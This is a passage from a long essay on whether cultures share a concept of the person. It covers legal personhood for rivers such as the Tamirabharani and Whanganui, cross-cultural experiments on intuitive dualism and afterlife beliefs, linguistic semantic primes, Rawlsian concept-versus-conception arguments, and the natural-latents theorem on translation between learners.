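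Uttarakhand's government appealed because it feared that flood victims could sue the rivers' guardians, according to Down To Earth's *SC stays Uttarakhand HC order declaring Ganga, Yamuna living entities*. A legal person with duties as well as rights can be sued, and the government did not want to pay for flood damage.

The Supreme Court of India stayed the ruling on 7 July 2017, suspending it while the appeal continued. Firstpost's *SC stays Uttarakhand HC order* (2017) reported both that the court had "stayed" the ruling and that it had "reversed" it, which would mean overturning it. Media Vigil's *Misreporting on rivers juristic, legal persons and living entities* (2017) quotes the order, a single sentence that begins "In the meantime", which shows that it was a stay. An office report from the court still listed the appeal as pending that November, and judges in Madras still described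 the ruling as stayed in July 2026.

Those judges were deciding *Sivanupandian v District Collector* (2026) in the Madras High Court. The case began as a dispute about a pavilion on the bank of the Tamirabharani, a river in Tamil Nadu. The man who ran it had walled in a stone hall about 400 years old and charged bathers a fee, and officials wanted him out. The judges upheld the eviction. They also learned that thousands of Hindus come to the river to perform rites for the dead and throw in clothes, slippers and other belongings. In three weeks in May 2026, collectors removed 86 to 90 tonnes of clothes. Turtles suffocate in the cloth, and people who gather the waste cut themselves on broken glass.

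The judges recognised the Tamirabharani as a person "not because it is a river but because She is a deity". This let them avoid the stayed Ganges ruling. They cited older cases in which a deity's standing depended on the faith of its worshippers, and noted that Hindus hold a festival for the river every 12 years. They gave the river only the right not to be polluted, with no duties or liabilities, so a flood victim could not use the ruling to sue it.

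The judges banned people from dumping clothes and other articles but still allowed them to immerse ashes in unfired clay pots that dissolve. They explained that they had not relied only on existing pollution laws because those laws had failed and worshippers were citing religious freedom against a ban. The judges asked the objectors whether they were entitled to desecrate their own goddess, and reported that the objectors had no answer.

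Sunder Raj welcomes the ruling and thinks rivers are best given rights without duties. He says New Zealand gave the Whanganui only rights, but the Act expressly gives Te Awa Tupua duties and liabilities too. The Madras ruling therefore differs from the New Zealand model on this point.

| | How it gained rights | Who can act for it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whanganui River | Settlement with Māori, then an Act | Two appointees | No control over use of the water |
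| Nature in Ecuador | Constitution | Anyone | People may still benefit from natural resources |
| Atrato River | Court ruling for river communities | Government and community guardians | Rights only to care and restoration |
| Ganges and Yamuna | Court ruling citing cases on idols | Three officials | Stayed since July 2017 |
| Tamirabharani | Court ruling that a deity is a person | No guardian named | Only a right not to be polluted |

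### Tribal laws and their opponents

Indigenous governments in North America have recently recognised rivers as legal persons under their own laws, without seeking a state court's approval. The Colorado River Indian Tribes, based in Parker, Arizona, voted to do so for the Colorado River in November 2025. Calderón reports in *Colorado River Indian Tribes vote to recognize river as a legal person* that present and future tribal councils must consider the river's needs in their decisions. The tribes' attorney general was to rewrite the water code to reflect this. The law binds the tribes' own government, but most of the river's water is outside their authority.

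A campaign by girls aged 10 to 17 led the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, to pass a similar resolution. According to Upworthy, it began when they saw visitors moving river stones that shelter a large salamander. Elders told the girls to start with the water. On 8 January 2026 the tribal council unanimously recognised five rights of the Longperson, a connected system of waters with its head in the Great Smoky Mountains and its feet in the Gulf of Mexico. The rights include flowing unobstructed and being free of pollution. The girls have since backed a campaign to remove a disused dam that blocks migrating fish.

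The Anishinabek Nation (2026), which represents 39 First Nations in Ontario, went further at its fall assembly, where its chiefs recognised ten rights of nature and proposed a tribunal to hear complaints. Chief Taynar Simpson, whose community had made Rice Lake a legal person in 2025, called the lake "a living relative". The resolution describes waters, lands, plants, animals and all beings in Creation as alive. Alec Keeper, from an Ojibwe community that is also Anishinaabe, told Hallowell only that some stones were alive. Keeper was describing stones he knew, while the chiefs were writing a rule for future cases. But they left each First Nation to recognise particular lakes, forests or species by its own resolution, which is closer to how Keeper judged stones.

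Opponents have had more success against laws passed by American cities and states. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, adopted a bill of rights for Lake Erie that let residents sue on the lake's behalf. A farm business challenged it, and a federal court struck it down in 2020 as unconstitutionally vague. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the judge wrote that its drafters used "language that sounds powerful but has no practical meaning". The drafters had not decided how to balance protecting the lake against nearby farming.

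The same briefing describes a failed bill in Hawaii that would have made coral reefs and watersheds legal persons. Any individual could have sued on their behalf if a "science-backed claim" accompanied the suit. Ohio, Florida, Idaho and Utah have passed laws banning rights of nature, according to CELDF's *State of Rights of Nature 2026 Report* (2026). CELDF, an American legal group, was responsible for the first modern rights-of-nature law, in 2006. It complains that some supporters have weakened their own proposals until they protect almost nothing.

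The objection in Toledo was about the law's clarity, not whether a lake can be a person, and a court could raise the same objection to a law on companies. Gellers (2025) notes that legal theorists disagree about whether nature can qualify as a legal person. But if legal personhood doesn't require a mind, the lack of one can't be the reason to exclude a lake and admit a company.

### Whether an ancestor is a legal person

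In *When a River Becomes a Person*, Kramm (2020) argues that the Whanganui River's legal personhood rests on an understanding of the river as a living whole and as the spiritual ancestor of the Whanganui tribes. Gerrard Albert, the tribes' lead negotiator, explained why they sought this status: "we consider the river an ancestor and always have".

Kramm thinks the Act also needs an account of the river's wellbeing that people from different cultures could accept, and two further duties to protect it. He adapts the capability approach, which judges how well a person's life is going by what they can actually do and be. A river might do well, for example, if it can flow freely and support fish. People could accept this account without accepting the river as kin. The Whanganui witness Turama Hawira told the Waitangi Tribunal about dead eels on the banks and said that if he was the river, he was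 dying. A biologist who thinks of the river as a habitat could agree with him about the eels and the state of the water.

Salmond doubts that "legal person" describes the ancestor. She writes that a *tupua* is a being from the ancestral realm and "is precisely not a person". She describes a river as a community of fish, plants, people, ancestors and water, linked by descent. She cites the Indigenous lawyer Carwyn Jones, who calls legal personality for the river a modernist device.

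Part of the disagreement is about what "person" means. If a person is a participant in social life with claims and duties, a river seems to qualify when people name it in introducing themselves, mourn over it and feel obliged to care for it, whether or not it is an individual. The Act also allows for many members, since it describes Te Awa Tupua as a single entity made of many elements and communities. But Salmond's objection still applies to how the law separates people from the river. If Te Awa Tupua sued a Whanganui family for polluting the water, a court would treat them as claimant and defendant, though a family that says "I am the River" might see the pollution as an injury to itself.

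Tănăsescu (2020), in *Rights of Nature, Legal Personality, and Indigenous Philosophies*, compares Ecuador's constitution with New Zealand's Te Urewera Act of 2014, which made a forested national park in the Tūhoe homeland a legal entity with the rights of a person. He argues that Indigenous peoples took up the idea of rights of nature mainly for strategic reasons, because it helped them regain authority over land and water. On this view, the wording of the statutes may misstate what they believe. In *Understanding the Rights of Nature*, he also questions the common assumption that all such cases are fundamentally alike.

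The history supports him in part. CELDF's lawyers advised the drafters in Ecuador, so "Pacha Mama" entered the constitution alongside an idea American activists were already promoting. Toni Waho told the Tribunal that his Māori heart wanted the argument to stop but that his "Western mind" thought a solution might be possible. Viaene (2022), who has worked with Indigenous communities for many years, describes how Ricardo reflected on what a dam would do to his river and almost 220 communities. It never occurred to him to give the river rights. One man's account is weak evidence, but it fits the view that people can have strong ties to a river without thinking of them in legal terms. Strategy and belief can also go together, since Albert sought a useful status for a river he already regarded as an ancestor.

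Many places use much the same legal device, in which an entity holds rights and humans act for it. The device doesn't depend on shared beliefs about the entity, as Salomon's company shows. In 2022 Spain made a lagoon, the Mar Menor, a legal person, and its supporters did not have to claim descent from it or worship it. The status doesn't carry a fixed set of rights either. The Madras judges quoted an earlier Supreme Court opinion that the reasons for creating a legal person should set the limits of its rights. These laws alone therefore don't show that different peoples share a concept of the person.

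Some of these laws rest on a belief that the river or forest is an ancestor, a goddess or a living relative. All three beliefs imply that it can be wronged and that the people close to it are answerable for the wrong. A lagoon that is a legal person only by statute has claims in court, but its neighbours need not feel that they have let it down if it is harmed.

People who agree that a river can be wronged may still disagree about what wrongs it. The pilgrims at the Tamirabharani worship the river and throw their dead relatives' clothes into it as part of a religious duty. The judges regard this as an insult to the river. Both sides accept that the river is a goddess, but they disagree about what worshippers owe her. The judges settled the dispute by warning that they would treat further pollution as contempt of court.

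## What cross-cultural experiments find beneath stated beliefs

Tibetan monks who deny that they have a lasting self can still fear losing it. Some psychologists think such gaps between doctrine and feeling are common, and that people everywhere share much the same tacit assumptions about minds, whatever their doctrines. These assumptions guide people's judgements even if they have never put them into words. If the psychologists are right, a Vezo elder and an American nurse who describe the dead very differently may still assume the same things about what a mind does and how much it depends on a body.

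Luhrmann notes that all ethnographies describe people who think, feel, imagine and hope. This gives the hypothesis some support, but the ethnographers chose those verbs. To learn how people themselves categorize mental life, researchers need to ask them about particular abilities.

### Hungry beetles and loving ghosts

Luhrmann's comparative project included a study led by Kara Weisman, then a psychologist at Stanford, with a team of anthropologists and psychologists, according to UMass Amherst. The team questioned 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, and published the results in 2021. They asked simple questions about humans, animals and other things, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. Another question, reported by Inverse, was whether ghosts get hungry.

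The team used a statistical method called factor analysis to work out the categories from people's answers, rather than asking anyone to define a mind. Suppose people say that mice feel both hunger and pain, and that phones feel neither. The answers about hunger and pain then rise and fall together from one thing to the next. If people also say that phones can remember, the answers about memory follow a different pattern. Factor analysis identifies a small number of underlying factors that would account for such patterns. It also gives each ability a "loading" for each factor, a number showing how closely the ability follows that factor.

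Researchers can then check whether a factor found in Ghana matches one found in Thailand. A common measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x is an ability's loading in one country, y is its loading in the other, and the sums run over all the abilities. A value of 1 means the two patterns have the same shape, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

In all five countries, both adults and children separated cognitive abilities, such as remembering, from bodily sensations, such as hunger. The six-country survey about children's development found a similar division between early and late abilities. But the countries differed over social and emotional abilities such as love, which people grouped with the body in some places, with the mind in others, and as a third category elsewhere.

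Malle (2021) concluded in *What the mind is*, a commentary on the study, that people across diverse cultures share a conception of the mind even if scientists do not. People in the five countries did share part of that conception, but they placed affection, shame and guilt differently. These abilities matter more for personhood than the shared part because taking part in social life depends more heavily on them than on memory.

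The agreement may also come more from what people observe in the world than from anything built into the human mind. People who had noticed that phones store names without needing to eat, and that beetles eat but do not seem to learn names, would separate memory from hunger wherever they lived. The agreement would still be as useful to someone looking for a common concept, but the case that the assumption is innate would be weaker.

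People can also sort abilities into two groups without believing that the groups can exist apart. Drivers distinguish a car's engine from its brakes without supposing that the brakes could go on working after the car has been scrapped. The sorting therefore doesn't show whether people think a mind could outlast or leave its body.

### Whether Penny changed bodies

Mind-body dualism is the view that the mind is distinct from the body and could exist without it. The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed that people are naturally drawn to this view, a theory called intuitive dualism. As Shtulman (2022) explains in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science*, the theory holds that humans evolved one way of understanding the wishes and beliefs of agents and another for understanding how physical objects move. The two are unconnected at first, so infants treat minds as separable from bodies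 and learn only through experience how closely minds and bodies are linked. This would help explain why so many societies believe in ghosts and spirit possession.

Many anthropologists have seen dualism, the idea that mind and body are separate, as a European habit of thought that people elsewhere acquire from schools and missionaries, if at all. In 2011 Emma Cohen and colleagues tested this view by asking people in Britain and on Marajó, an island in the Brazilian Amazon, how far various capacities depend on the body. The two groups sorted the capacities in much the same way, but differed more over which physical and biological properties sustain them. The answers did not fit earlier researchers' lists of "psychological" and "biological" capacities, and Cohen's team proposed sorting capacities by whether people think they depend on a body.

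In *Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism*, Chudek, McNamara and colleagues (2013) tried to avoid the word "mind", since other languages may have no equivalent. They made an animation about Penny, a pentagon who likes cake and finds her way through a maze to reach some. In the last scene, a wall blocks her path, and the gap in it is too small for her. She stops moving. A small triangle lying nearby then comes to life, looks towards the cake and slips through the gap. The researchers asked viewers to point to Penny, and took anyone who pointed to the triangle to believe that she had changed bodies.

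The viewers were 180 children aged 2 to 10 at a science museum in Vancouver, and 42 children and 38 adults from two villages on Yasawa, a remote Fijian island. The villagers had no computers and had seen few cartoons or films. Depending on the version of the animation, Penny moved towards the triangle or away from it before she stopped. In some versions, her eyes disappeared and a pair of eyes appeared on the triangle.

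When Penny moved away and the eyes stayed in place, 10% of viewers pointed to the triangle. When she moved towards it and the eyes were transferred, 70% did. For comparison, 4.4% had picked the wrong shape in an earlier scene where nothing suggested a change of body. In Canada, transferring a bow tie instead of the eyes had no significant effect.

Fijians pointed to the triangle somewhat more often than Canadians did overall, and each additional year of schooling lowered a Fijian's odds of doing so by about 20%. Age made no significant difference. These results do not fit the idea that people learn dualism from Western culture, which predicts that older Canadian children and Fijians with more schooling would point to the triangle more often.

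These results are good evidence that people do not need a Western education to follow a mind from one body to another, but weaker evidence that people see minds as separable by default. Most viewers followed Penny into the triangle only when the animation gave them strong hints. Some may also have taken "Penny" to mean whichever shape was going after the cake. Chudek and colleagues reply that moving eyes should not matter if viewers read the name that way, but the eyes had a clear effect only in Canada. In Fiji, versions with and without the transfer did not differ significantly.

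Penny also always has a body, so she is more like the spirits of Mayotte, who speak through one medium after another, than like a mind that survives without a body. The experiments that come closest to testing whether people believe in such a mind are those in which participants answer questions about the dead.

### What remains of Bill's grandmother

Astuti and Harris asked the Vezo which of a dead man's functions had stopped, and other researchers have since asked people elsewhere similar questions. Researchers usually take it as a sign of dualism when more people say that knowledge or love continues after death than say that hunger does.

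Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitive Dualism and Afterlife Beliefs*, looked for this gap in six populations, including non-Western societies with varied beliefs. They found it, but most answers from most participants in every population were not dualist. They concluded that people default to intuitive materialism, the view that mental states end when the body dies. In their account, people can think of someone as either an agent or a physical object, which allows them to imagine a mind without a body but does not incline them to do so.

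A much larger survey by Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, found a similar result. The researchers questioned 10,195 adults in 24 countries about a man called Bill, who was very close to his grandmother. The two walked in the park every week, and afterwards she cooked his favourite food. When she died, a doctor told Bill she was dead in one version of the story, and a priest told him she was with God in the other. Outside Christian settings, the researchers replaced the priest with a suitable figure, such as a rabbi or an imam.

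Participants then answered yes or no to six questions. Three were about states the researchers called bodily: whether she can still be hungry, has a functioning brain and can hear Bill's voice. Three were about mental states: whether she knows what his favourite food is, wants to talk to him and loves him. The table gives the percentage who said yes in five of the countries and in the whole sample.

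| | Hungry | Working brain | Hears | Knows | Wants to talk | Loves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 2 | 7 | 17 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| United States | 4 | 9 | 43 | 50 | 52 | 69 |
| Japan | 3 | 8 | 34 | 59 | 66 | 75 |
| India | 28 | 42 | 52 | 65 | 59 | 73 |
| Singapore | 13 | 26 | 51 | 65 | 72 | 82 |
| All 24 countries | 5 | 11 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 59 |

On average, people said that 47.4% of the mental states continued but only 16.1% of the bodily ones, and the share was higher for mental states in every country. Yet about two-thirds of all answers said that a state had stopped. In 19 of the 24 countries, the most common response was that all six states had stopped. The exceptions were China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore.

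### One set of answers, two conclusions

Researchers can use these results to support either theory, depending on how they summarise them. In a hypothetical village of ten people, six say that everything stops at death, and four say that love continues but hunger does not. Since 40% say that love continues and 0% say that hunger does, a researcher who compares these percentages finds dualism. A researcher who classifies each person by their answers finds that most are materialists.

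One summary of the same survey, also titled *Does she still love and feel hungry?*, calls dualism culturally universal and, a few sentences later, calls intuitive materialism the cross-cultural norm. The fuller account more cautiously describes both kinds of belief as widespread.

The most common response, given by 39% of participants, was that all six of the dead woman's states had stopped. The other 61% said that at least one continued, so the survey does not show that most people are consistent materialists. Only 2% said that all six continued, so hardly anyone thought of her as carrying on just as before.

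A better way to decide between the theories is to compare these answers with what people say when asked directly about an afterlife. If dualism is a tacit assumption, it should appear even among people who reject an afterlife. Only 5.8% of the sample rejected life after death but still said that something of the grandmother continued, while 19.4% expressed some belief in an afterlife but said that all six states had stopped. Stated belief was more common than the proposed intuition, the reverse of what intuitive dualism predicts. Pew Research Center's *Beliefs about the afterlife* (2025) also reports that many adults across the countries it surveyed think there is definitely or probably life after death.

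This counts against intuitive dualism, though the yes-or-no answers are ambiguous. Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that someone may say the grandmother still loves Bill because saying no sounds cold. Someone else may believe in heaven but answer no because they think the dead no longer remember their earthly lives. Careless answers could also explain some of the mismatches, although the team excluded 340 people who failed an attention check.

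More religious people said that more states continued after death, and people who heard the priest's version were about 10% more likely to say that a state continued. But such answers were not more common overall in countries where people saw religion as more important. The highest rates were in Singapore, China, India and Japan, and of these only India scored as particularly religious. Hoogeveen and colleagues note that more than 70% of people in China venerate their ancestors, although fewer than 20% belong to a religion. Regularly making offerings to a dead grandmother may do more than church membership to lead people to judge that her mind continues.

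The survey's participants could all read and use the internet, and many were students, which limits how far its findings generalize. In most countries, answers about hearing followed the same pattern as answers about love and knowledge, but in India and China they did not. When the researchers counted hearing as a mental state, the estimated gap between mental and bodily states shrank by about a third, though it remained large. Weisman's team had found a similar inconsistency with love. A "dualism" score may therefore not measure quite the same thing in every country.

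### Food in heaven

In a study on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, many people who believe in an afterlife did not imagine it as a life of the mind, which makes dualism harder to defend. Watson-Jones, Busch and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Body Survive Death?*, compared 114 people there, almost all Presbyterian, with 114 people in Austin, Texas. They adapted the Vezo stories into one about a man called David. In one version he dies in hospital, and in the other he has a good funeral with his family and is "now with God". Participants answered seven questions about his body and seven about his mind. The table gives the average number of functions people thought still worked.

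| | Hospital story: body | Hospital story: mind | Religious story: body | Religious story: mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanna | 0.28 | 1.15 | 4.03 | 2.98 |
| Austin | 0.74 | 1.78 | 2.40 | 3.81 |

After hearing the religious story, people on Tanna thought that more of David's bodily functions than his mental ones continued after death. One explained that God gives his legs power, and another that there is plenty of food in heaven. Watson-Jones and colleagues had expected something like this, because many people on the island read the Bible literally and Christian teaching includes the resurrection of the body. These believers expect the whole person to live again, so their belief in an afterlife is not evidence that they think minds can exist without bodies.

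The explanations also show that a yes or no can hide what people believe. Many people in both places said that David did not miss his children, but added that he would see them soon or had no worldly worries now. The researchers scored such answers as half a yes. A survey that recorded only the "no" would have wrongly suggested that these people thought David's mind had stopped, when they were describing him as content in heaven.

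This study classed hunger as a mental state, and its matching question about the body was whether David's stomach needs food. The 24-country survey classed hunger as a bodily state, so the same answer could be evidence for dualism in one study and against it in the other. Sorting the items differently might change the size of the reversal on Tanna, but several of the bodily items, such as a beating heart and moving legs, would count as bodily under any sorting.

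In *Descartes' Mistake* (2008), Hodge argued that afterlife beliefs count against intuitive dualism. According to Watson-Jones and colleagues, he later suggested that people think about the dead much as they think about an absent friend, as someone with a body who is somewhere else. This would explain why Odysseus can meet the dead and why people who believe in reincarnation look for a birthmark as proof that someone has returned.

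Some of the best evidence for assumptions beneath doctrine comes from beliefs about God. Shtulman describes experiments in which Michael Barlev and colleagues asked believers to judge statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Their doctrine holds that God is everywhere, but they were slower to accept that God can occupy the space inside a boulder than the space inside a church, and they made more mistakes about the boulder. They seem to have relied on both their church's idea of God and the idea of a being who, like a human, needs room.

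If speed reveals a default, the default is the opposite of the one Bloom proposed, since it gives a body to a God whose worshippers officially deny he has one. Children's answers point the same way. Young children are as likely to say that God eats and grows as that he thinks and talks, and they attribute more human properties to God than their parents do. A supporter of intuitive dualism could reply that a god learned from pictures of a bearded man is a poor test of what children assume without teaching. The reply has some force, but pictures seldom show Allah, and in India, where Hindu and Muslim children differed over him, the younger Hindu children still gave him nearly as many human properties as they gave the god Ganesha.

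*How to tell a dualist?* offers a way to accept both sets of findings by proposing that intuitions come from several soft constraints. Each constraint can override another, as some linguists think the rules of pronunciation do. One might lead people to treat a mind as separate from its body, while others might lead them to treat the two as connected. That would explain why people can imagine a ghost that passes through walls yet gets hungry. But the theory could fit almost any answer unless it predicts which constraint will override the others.

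### A word for "someone"

Most of these experiments depend on translation. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a critique of a study of moral judgement, questions whether notions such as "bad person" and "on purpose" are similar enough across cultures for researchers to compare answers numerically. The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard looked instead for meanings that every language can express.

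Anna Wierzbicka and her colleagues try to define a word using simpler ones, and continue until they reach words that nobody can define without going in a circle. They then check whether other languages have a word, phrase or word ending with the same meaning. Their list of about 65 basic meanings, which they call semantic primes, includes "I", "you", "people", "body" and "someone", but not "mind". Wierzbicka argued in 1989 that the English "mind" and the Russian *dusha*, usually translated as "soul", divide up a human being's inner life differently.

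On their account, "someone" can refer to beings that are not human. Wierzbicka's definition of "God" starts from the idea that God is someone, but not someone like people. If they are right, every language has an expression close to "person" in the neutral sense, which can include spirits and gods. This partly answers Mary Black's doubt about whether the Ojibwe have a category of persons, since Ojibwe speakers distinguish *awiya*, "somebody", from *gegoo*, "something".

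Critics can object that linguists have applied Wierzbicka and Goddard's method in detail to only a few dozen of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The method also allows one word to have two meanings, so where a language uses the same word for "someone" and "who", Wierzbicka and Goddard count "someone" as a separate sense. Separating senses is often reasonable, as with the English word "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place that holds money. But it makes a missing prime hard to recognise, because a researcher who expects to find the prime can usually pick out a sense that fits.

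A more serious problem is that words with a shared meaning may apply to different things in different languages. A Russian who sees an unfamiliar beetle asks *kto eto?* ("who is that?"), where an English speaker would ask what it is. Russians do not think that beetles have claims on them. The linguistic evidence therefore supports the claim that every language studied distinguishes someone from something, but it does not show that the distinction is always drawn in the same place or that being "someone" brings any standing.

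### Minds and obligations

Like the Vezo study, the experiments rarely cover what people owe a beetle, a ghost or a dead grandmother. According to Inverse, Weisman's team did ask whether robots deserve moral treatment, but the groupings they reported are of mental abilities.

As with newborns, people's judgements about the minds of patients can differ from their judgements about the patients' standing. Hoogeveen and colleagues cite research in which religious people attributed more mental abilities to the dead than to living patients in a vegetative state. Yet nurses feed and wash these patients, the law protects them, and their families do not hold funerals for them. If standing depended only on how much mind people see in someone, they would treat these patients as more absent than the dead.

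Researchers could test whether beliefs about a being's mind are connected to beliefs about what it is owed by asking about both. They might ask whether Bill's dead grandmother can still hear him, and then whether he would wrong her by breaking a promise he made at her bedside. If the answers varied together in Vanuatu, Ghana and Texas, shared assumptions about minds would explain much of who counts as a person. If they did not, her standing would depend on something else, such as her place in the family or what Bill had said to her while she was alive.

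## One concept or many, and whether a learner could find a shared referent

Two people can give the same answers about what a dead grandmother can still do and have different ideas of what a person is. If an Ojibwe hunter, a Tallensi elder, a judge from Madras and a surgeon from Osaka met with a good interpreter, the interpreter would probably translate one word from each as "person", and the four would disagree about whether it applied to thunder, a dead father, a river and a patient on a ventilator.

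People in different cultures may share one concept of a person but hold rival conceptions of it. They may each rely on some criteria from an overlapping set, none of which is essential. Or they may have several concepts that the interpreter has made to look alike. The answer affects whether a nonhuman learner, such as an AI system, could find out what they are all talking about, because there may be no single thing to find.

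### Rival conceptions of one concept

The usual model for this answer is the American philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the concept of justice and conceptions of it. Seven Pillars Institute's *Justice, Concept of & Conception of* explains that he identified the concept by its role, which is to assign rights and duties and settle how a society divides its benefits. A conception of justice is an interpretation of that role.

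The reference entry *Justice, concept of* (2015) quotes Rawls as saying that people with different conceptions of justice can still agree, among other things, that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons. People can agree on this without agreeing on who counts as a person. A Virginian slaveholder could have accepted the rule while denying that it protected slaves.

If the role of the concept of a person is to pick out beings who have claims on others and can be held to account, then a Gusii elder who waits until a child acquires sense to count it as a person and an American parent who counts a newborn as one are interpreting the same role differently.

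The best evidence for this answer is that people on opposite sides give each other reasons and understand them. The captain who bought Olaudah Equiano rejected his arguments that the sale was unlawful but evidently understood them, since he complained that Equiano talked too much English. In Japan, both sides of the dispute over brain death knew that its outcome would decide whether a surgeon could remove a beating heart.

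One way to check whether two people share a concept of a person is to ask each what would follow if the other were right. People who accept brain death as death and people who reject it would give much the same list, including the end of treatment, a funeral and the possible removal of organs. The Wari' mother who calls her baby unfinished is a harder case. Asked what would follow if the baby were already finished, she might say that her milk no longer helped to make it kin. An American campaigner against abortion would not recognise that as a consequence of anything he believes.

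So the answer works best for people who already share a legal system or a dispute. It also has trouble with the role itself, because claims and duties often don't go together, as with slaves, who had duties but hardly any claims, and newborns, who have claims but no duties.

### A cluster of criteria

The things a concept covers also need not all share a feature. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of games. Chess has winners, patience has only one player, and a child throwing a ball against a wall follows hardly any rules, but each resembles some other games. Hallowell's account of Ojibwe persons is similar, since he did not expect them all to have every ability of a person to the same degree.

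Some of the cases discussed so far fit this pattern well.

| | Answers for what it does | Others owe it something | Has recognised kin | Thought to have a mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave in the American South | Yes | Hardly anything in law | Not by masters | Yes |
| Newborn in the United States | No | Yes | Yes | Feelings, but not yet reason |
| Dead Suku elder | Yes, relatives reproach him | Yes, they bring him gifts | Yes | Apparently, since they speak to him |
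| Whanganui River | Yes, by statute | Yes | Yes, the Whanganui tribes | Not required by the Act |
| Company | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No column has a plain "yes" in every row, but each of these beings resembles at least one other in several respects. This pattern would explain why people often describe personhood as a matter of degree, as Menkiti does, and why they hesitate over particular cases.

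Researchers could test whether personhood is one concept or many with the method Weisman's team used to study mental abilities. They would ask people in several countries whether it is wrong to break a promise to a given being, and whether that being can be blamed, should have a funeral and can own things. If the answers varied together in every country, one concept would be the simplest explanation. If they formed overlapping groups and no single question was decisive, a cluster concept would fit better. If the groups in Ghana differed from those in Thailand, the two countries would probably have different concepts.

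The cluster answer is too easy to defend unless it specifies which criteria count and how many a being must meet, because otherwise any case can be fitted into the cluster afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice takes a more demanding approach, looking for elements that recur when people apply the word "justice" to single actions, laws and whole societies. For personhood, the best candidate for a recurring element is that somebody owes the being something. A slave's master denied this, but the slave's family and fellow captives did not. If the element did recur in every case, the cluster would have a core, and the answer would be closer to Rawls's model.

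### Several concepts behind one English word

Translation supports the third answer. The Makuna word *masa* works partly like a pronoun, and the nearest Ojibwe word to "person" that Mary Black found can cover all living things. An Akan speaker who says that a cruel man "is not a person" is judging his conduct. English has a similar ambiguity. A lawyer can sensibly say that a company is a person but not really a person, which she couldn't do with a whale and the word "mammal".

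Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) note that philosophers already divide the English word "person" into moral agents, which have responsibilities, and moral patients, which have rights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by this team based mainly at the AI company Google DeepMind, argues that personhood "isn't one thing" but a tool, or a set of tools, that societies change to suit new problems.

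People can test whether their dispute is only about a word by dropping the word and seeing whether they still disagree. Anne Salmond wrote that the ancestral being in the Whanganui River is precisely not a person, while the Act makes it a legal person. If both sides dropped "person", they could agree that the river is an ancestor, that people owe it care and that two appointees may go to court for it. Much of the dispute would disappear, but they would still differ over whether a court can separate the river from the families who say they are the river.

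Without the word "person", Equiano and the captain would still disagree about whether anyone could sell him. John Duck and a sceptic would still disagree about whether the boulder in the potato patch had answered him. The sceptic could agree with Duck that anything able to answer a question about its past deserves to be asked politely. Their disagreement would then be about the boulder, which is a sign that they share an idea of what it is to be someone.

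The evidence therefore doesn't favour a single answer to whether people share a concept of the person. Masters and slaves seem to have shared one but disagreed about who it applied to. Companies and ancestors probably have little in common except that English speakers call both "persons" and both are thought able to hold claims. For distant communities, the case for a shared concept is strongest when it rests on how they blame people and keep promises, and weakest when it rests on a translator's choice of word.

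### When one learner's idea translates into another's

All these tests involve people who can question one another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask more generally when one learner can be certain that its concept translates into another's, even without knowing how the other thinks. They mention humans from different cultures as one example of such learners.

Two theories can make exactly the same predictions while using quite different concepts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In practice, translation usually works anyway. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before they hear it.

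Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who each build a model of the same world. Each model includes a latent variable, something the learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. For a doctor who sees a rash and a fever, measles is a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell write Λ for a latent variable and X₁ and X₂ for two observations.

The first requirement is agreement on observables, meaning that both models give the same probability to every combination of observations:

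P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

Mediation means that the latent variable explains everything that connects the two observations. Once a learner knows Λ, seeing one observation tells it nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that a learner can work out Λ from either observation alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), where f₁ and f₂ are rules for working out Λ from each observation. If the rules are only roughly reliable, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) measure the remaining uncertainty about Λ in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

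A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Anyone can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas. Once they know the temperature, knowing the exact motion of the molecules in one corner doesn't help them predict the motion in a distant corner.

Their theorem on translation assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that each one's latent variable satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that any latent variable Bob might use determines hers if and only if hers is also redundant. If Bob's is a natural latent too, each determines the other, so the two variables contain the same information even if Alice and Bob name them differently.

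Redundancy is enough because anything the two observations have in common must pass through Bob's latent variable, which is the only connection he has left between them. Alice can read her latent variable from either observation, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use the first observation, X₁, as his latent variable, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing new about it from X₂. He could equally use X₂. For Bob's latent variable to contain Alice's in both cases, she must be able to recover hers from either observation.

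In *Artificial Persons* (2026), the philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take from Rawls the view that a person is a being capable of a sense of justice and of forming and pursuing its own idea of a good life. Roughly, they would identify persons by looking at a being's conduct, while Leibo and colleagues, who think communities confer personhood, would look at how others treat it. Alice can be sure that her idea of a person translates into both of theirs only if she can recognise persons from their conduct alone and also from how others treat them alone.

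The theorem gives conditions that guarantee a shared idea. If Alice's idea doesn't meet them, she and Bob may still happen to have the same one.

### Ninety agreements in a hundred

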